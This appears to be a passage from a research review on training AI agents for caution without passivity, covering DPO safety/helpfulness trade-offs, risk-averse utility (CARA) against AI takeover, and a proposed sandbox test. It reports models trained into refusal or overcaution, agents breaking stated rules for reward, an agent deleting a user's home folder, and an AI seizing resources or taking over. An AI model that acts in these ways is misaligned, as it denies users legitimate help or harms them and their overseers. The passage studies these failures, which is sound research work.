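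Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO, first for safety and then for helpfulness. The share of the safety gain that survived is:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness only) / (safety after safety only − safety after helpfulness only)

Plaut found that an average of 84% of the gain from safety training remained after subsequent helpfulness training, with a range of 64% to 105% across models and settings. For example, if safety training alone gave a safety score of 2.5 and helpfulness training alone gave 1.5, a model trained for safety and then helpfulness would score 2.34. In the opposite order, almost none of the gain in helpfulness survived safety training.

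What survived may have been partly passivity. Across all the training runs, safer models were less helpful, and a straight line through the changes in the two scores explained 77% of the variation. Training for both at once gave another point on the same line. Plaut's typical scores for different kinds of behaviour show why a high safety score is ambiguous:

| Behaviour | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
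| Refuses completely | 3 | 0 |
| Points out what is unclear and offers options, without acting | 3 | 2 |
| Gathers information, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |
| Completes the task with only minor risks | 2 | 3 |
| Completes the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |

The training data included examples of models that were both safe and helpful, but none of the trained models learned to be both. Plaut suggests that the cause may be a limitation of DPO or too little data, and the dataset for training on both safety and helpfulness was much smaller than the others. Shen's agents improved on both. One difference is that they tried strategies in the environment and were rewarded for the work itself, while Plaut's models learned through DPO from a fixed set of episodes.

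Plaut acknowledges that the helpfulness training may have been ineffective, in which case it would leave any earlier training in place. Reinforcement learning on task reward could be more damaging, since it can reward violations, as it did in Shen's tasks. Shen's experiments went from task reward to penalty, so they don't show how quickly an agent trained with the penalty would lose its caution under task reward alone.

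Refusing can also be unsafe. In another ToolEmu task, the agent has to send a fire crew to a burning building, and Plaut notes that refusing could be one of the least safe responses.

### Teaching an attitude to risk

Another approach is to train a general attitude to risk and hope that it carries over to every situation. Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose this as protection against a future AI whose goals conflict with its developers'. Such an AI might try to seize resources, and they want it to prefer a modest payment for cooperating. They recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), under which the value of having resources worth w dollars is:

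u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

The coefficient α sets how risk-averse the AI is. With α = 0.01, $40 for certain has a value of 0.33 and an even chance of $100 or nothing has a value of 0.32, so the AI takes the $40. No amount of resources w can have a value above 1. If an AI has a 50% chance of taking over the world and gets nothing if it fails, the attempt is therefore worth at most 0.5. If the AI thinks there is a 51% chance that its developers will pay what they promised, it prefers to cooperate when 0.51 × u(payment) exceeds 0.5, and $394 is enough. An AI that maximised its expected resources would demand most of the world in return for cooperating. Under CARA, an AI's choices between gambles also don't depend on how much it already has.

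Too much risk aversion causes a different problem. Suppose the AI can steal $10 with a 99% chance of success, or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With α = 0.01, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09. With α = 1, stealing has an expected utility of 0.99 and cooperating 0.51, because expected utility then depends almost entirely on the chance of getting any money at all. Thornley and MacAskill argue that a wide range of α avoids both problems, which makes a suitable level of risk aversion easier to achieve.

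Developers can safely train risk aversion only on small gambles, but it is needed when the stakes are enormous. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to make risk-averse choices at low stakes, then offered it choices with stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude higher. The untrained model chose the safe, cooperative option about 2% of the time, compared with about 70% after training on worked answers and 52% after DPO. Results were similar for smaller and larger models and for two other model families. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training carries over to high stakes, but not consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe, since even the best models took the risky option in about 30% of cases.

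Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to teach the attitude without showing models the test format. They wrote a constitution, a short set of first-person statements that describe a risk-averse character and give the CARA formula. Training then proceeded as follows:

1. The model answers open-ended questions about decisions, such as how to divide a research budget.
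2. A frozen copy of the model, with the constitution in its instructions, calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of those answers.
3. Training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's, until it behaves as if it had the constitution in its instructions.

Dhoot and colleagues tested four models of 9 to 31 billion parameters. The two Gemma models came close to the behaviour of the copies with the constitution, but the two Qwen models improved much less. They also tested the models in altered formats, for instance by making the model act through a tool or by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely". On these tests the best versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on the original format. For the Gemma models, training on the original format worked as well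 or better. The figures of 90% and 95% come from the best of 12 versions, so they overstate what a developer could expect from a single constitution.

Some models became too cautious. Dhoot and colleagues included gambles that a CARA agent with α = 0.01 should narrowly accept or refuse, and the larger Gemma model was overcautious on all of them. As another side effect, all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate reward. Statements about character, such as "I am risk-averse", worked better on every model than instructions about what to do in particular situations.

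Anthropic also trains its Claude models on a written description of their intended values and behaviour, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), and says the document plays a crucial role in training. The company believes that explaining its reasons makes good values more likely to develop, but concedes that Claude's outputs might not always follow the document. A developer could write into such a document that the model should accept a worse expected outcome in return for lower variance, as the careful agent does when it gives up 0.10 in average task reward to avoid a rare disaster. The developer would still need to test whether the model makes this trade in a live system.

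CARA risk aversion wouldn't necessarily make the hurried agent more careful. It concerns resources the AI itself controls, but a wiped database is the customer's loss. The experiments also ask models to choose between gambles with stated odds. An agent about to run a delete command isn't told the odds, and the hurried agent's main failing is that it doesn't try to find them out.

### From cheap violations to grave ones

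Developers can penalise common, minor violations thousands of times in training, so it would be very useful if the caution agents learn from them extended to rare, serious harms. There is reason to hope it can. Shen's agents learned from resource limits and then renewed out-of-date approvals in workflows they had never seen. An agent that has learned to check whether it still has permission will avoid many harms its developers never listed, so penalising it for skipping that check in a test folder could also protect the live database.

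The size of the effect is less encouraging. On the request-limited tasks, the penalty cut the violation rate about threefold, from 27.1% to 8.3%. If the same reduction applied to disasters, the hurried agent's disaster rate would fall from one in 10,000 episodes to about one in 33,000, still three times the owner's limit of one in 100,000. In the workflow where both evidence rules and permissions changed, the share of attempts that ended without safe completion fell only from 58% to 44%.

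Shen's agents also had a stated rule to follow and gained by breaking it. GPT-5.6, however, deleted a user's home folder by mistake while trying to make a temporary directory, and obeying every rule it had been given might not have prevented that. Caution about permissions would prevent such accidents only if the agent also became more careful about what its commands would do. The evidence so far covers willingness to obey rules far better than care about consequences.

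To test this directly, researchers could train an agent with a penalty on common, low-stakes mistakes, such as deleting shared test files without checking who uses them, and leave live databases out of training. They would then give it sandbox tasks in which it could delete a live database. In half of the tasks, the owner has authorised the deletion. In the other half, the database is still in use, which the agent can find out only by checking. A careful agent would delete the database only when the owner has authorised it. A passive agent would leave it alone in both versions, and a reckless one would delete it in both.

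The tests should vary the severity and type of harm separately. Replacing a test file with a live database raises the stakes but requires the same check, while keeping a customer's records from going to the wrong address requires a different one. If agents stayed careful when the severity changed but not when the type did, developers would need low-stakes training examples of every important precaution, though not of every disaster. In some tasks, stopping should also be harmful, as it would be halfway through a database move, so that inaction does not automatically count as safe.

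Researchers would need several training runs per method and two agents for comparison, one untrained and one trained on task reward alone. If the untrained agent wiped live databases in 10% of the test tasks and the careful agent in 1%, 1,000 attempts each would show a clear difference, with about 100 wiped databases against 10. Researchers should then continue training the careful agent on task reward alone and repeat the test at intervals, to see how long the caution lasts and whether the agent starts skipping its checks before it starts wiping databases.
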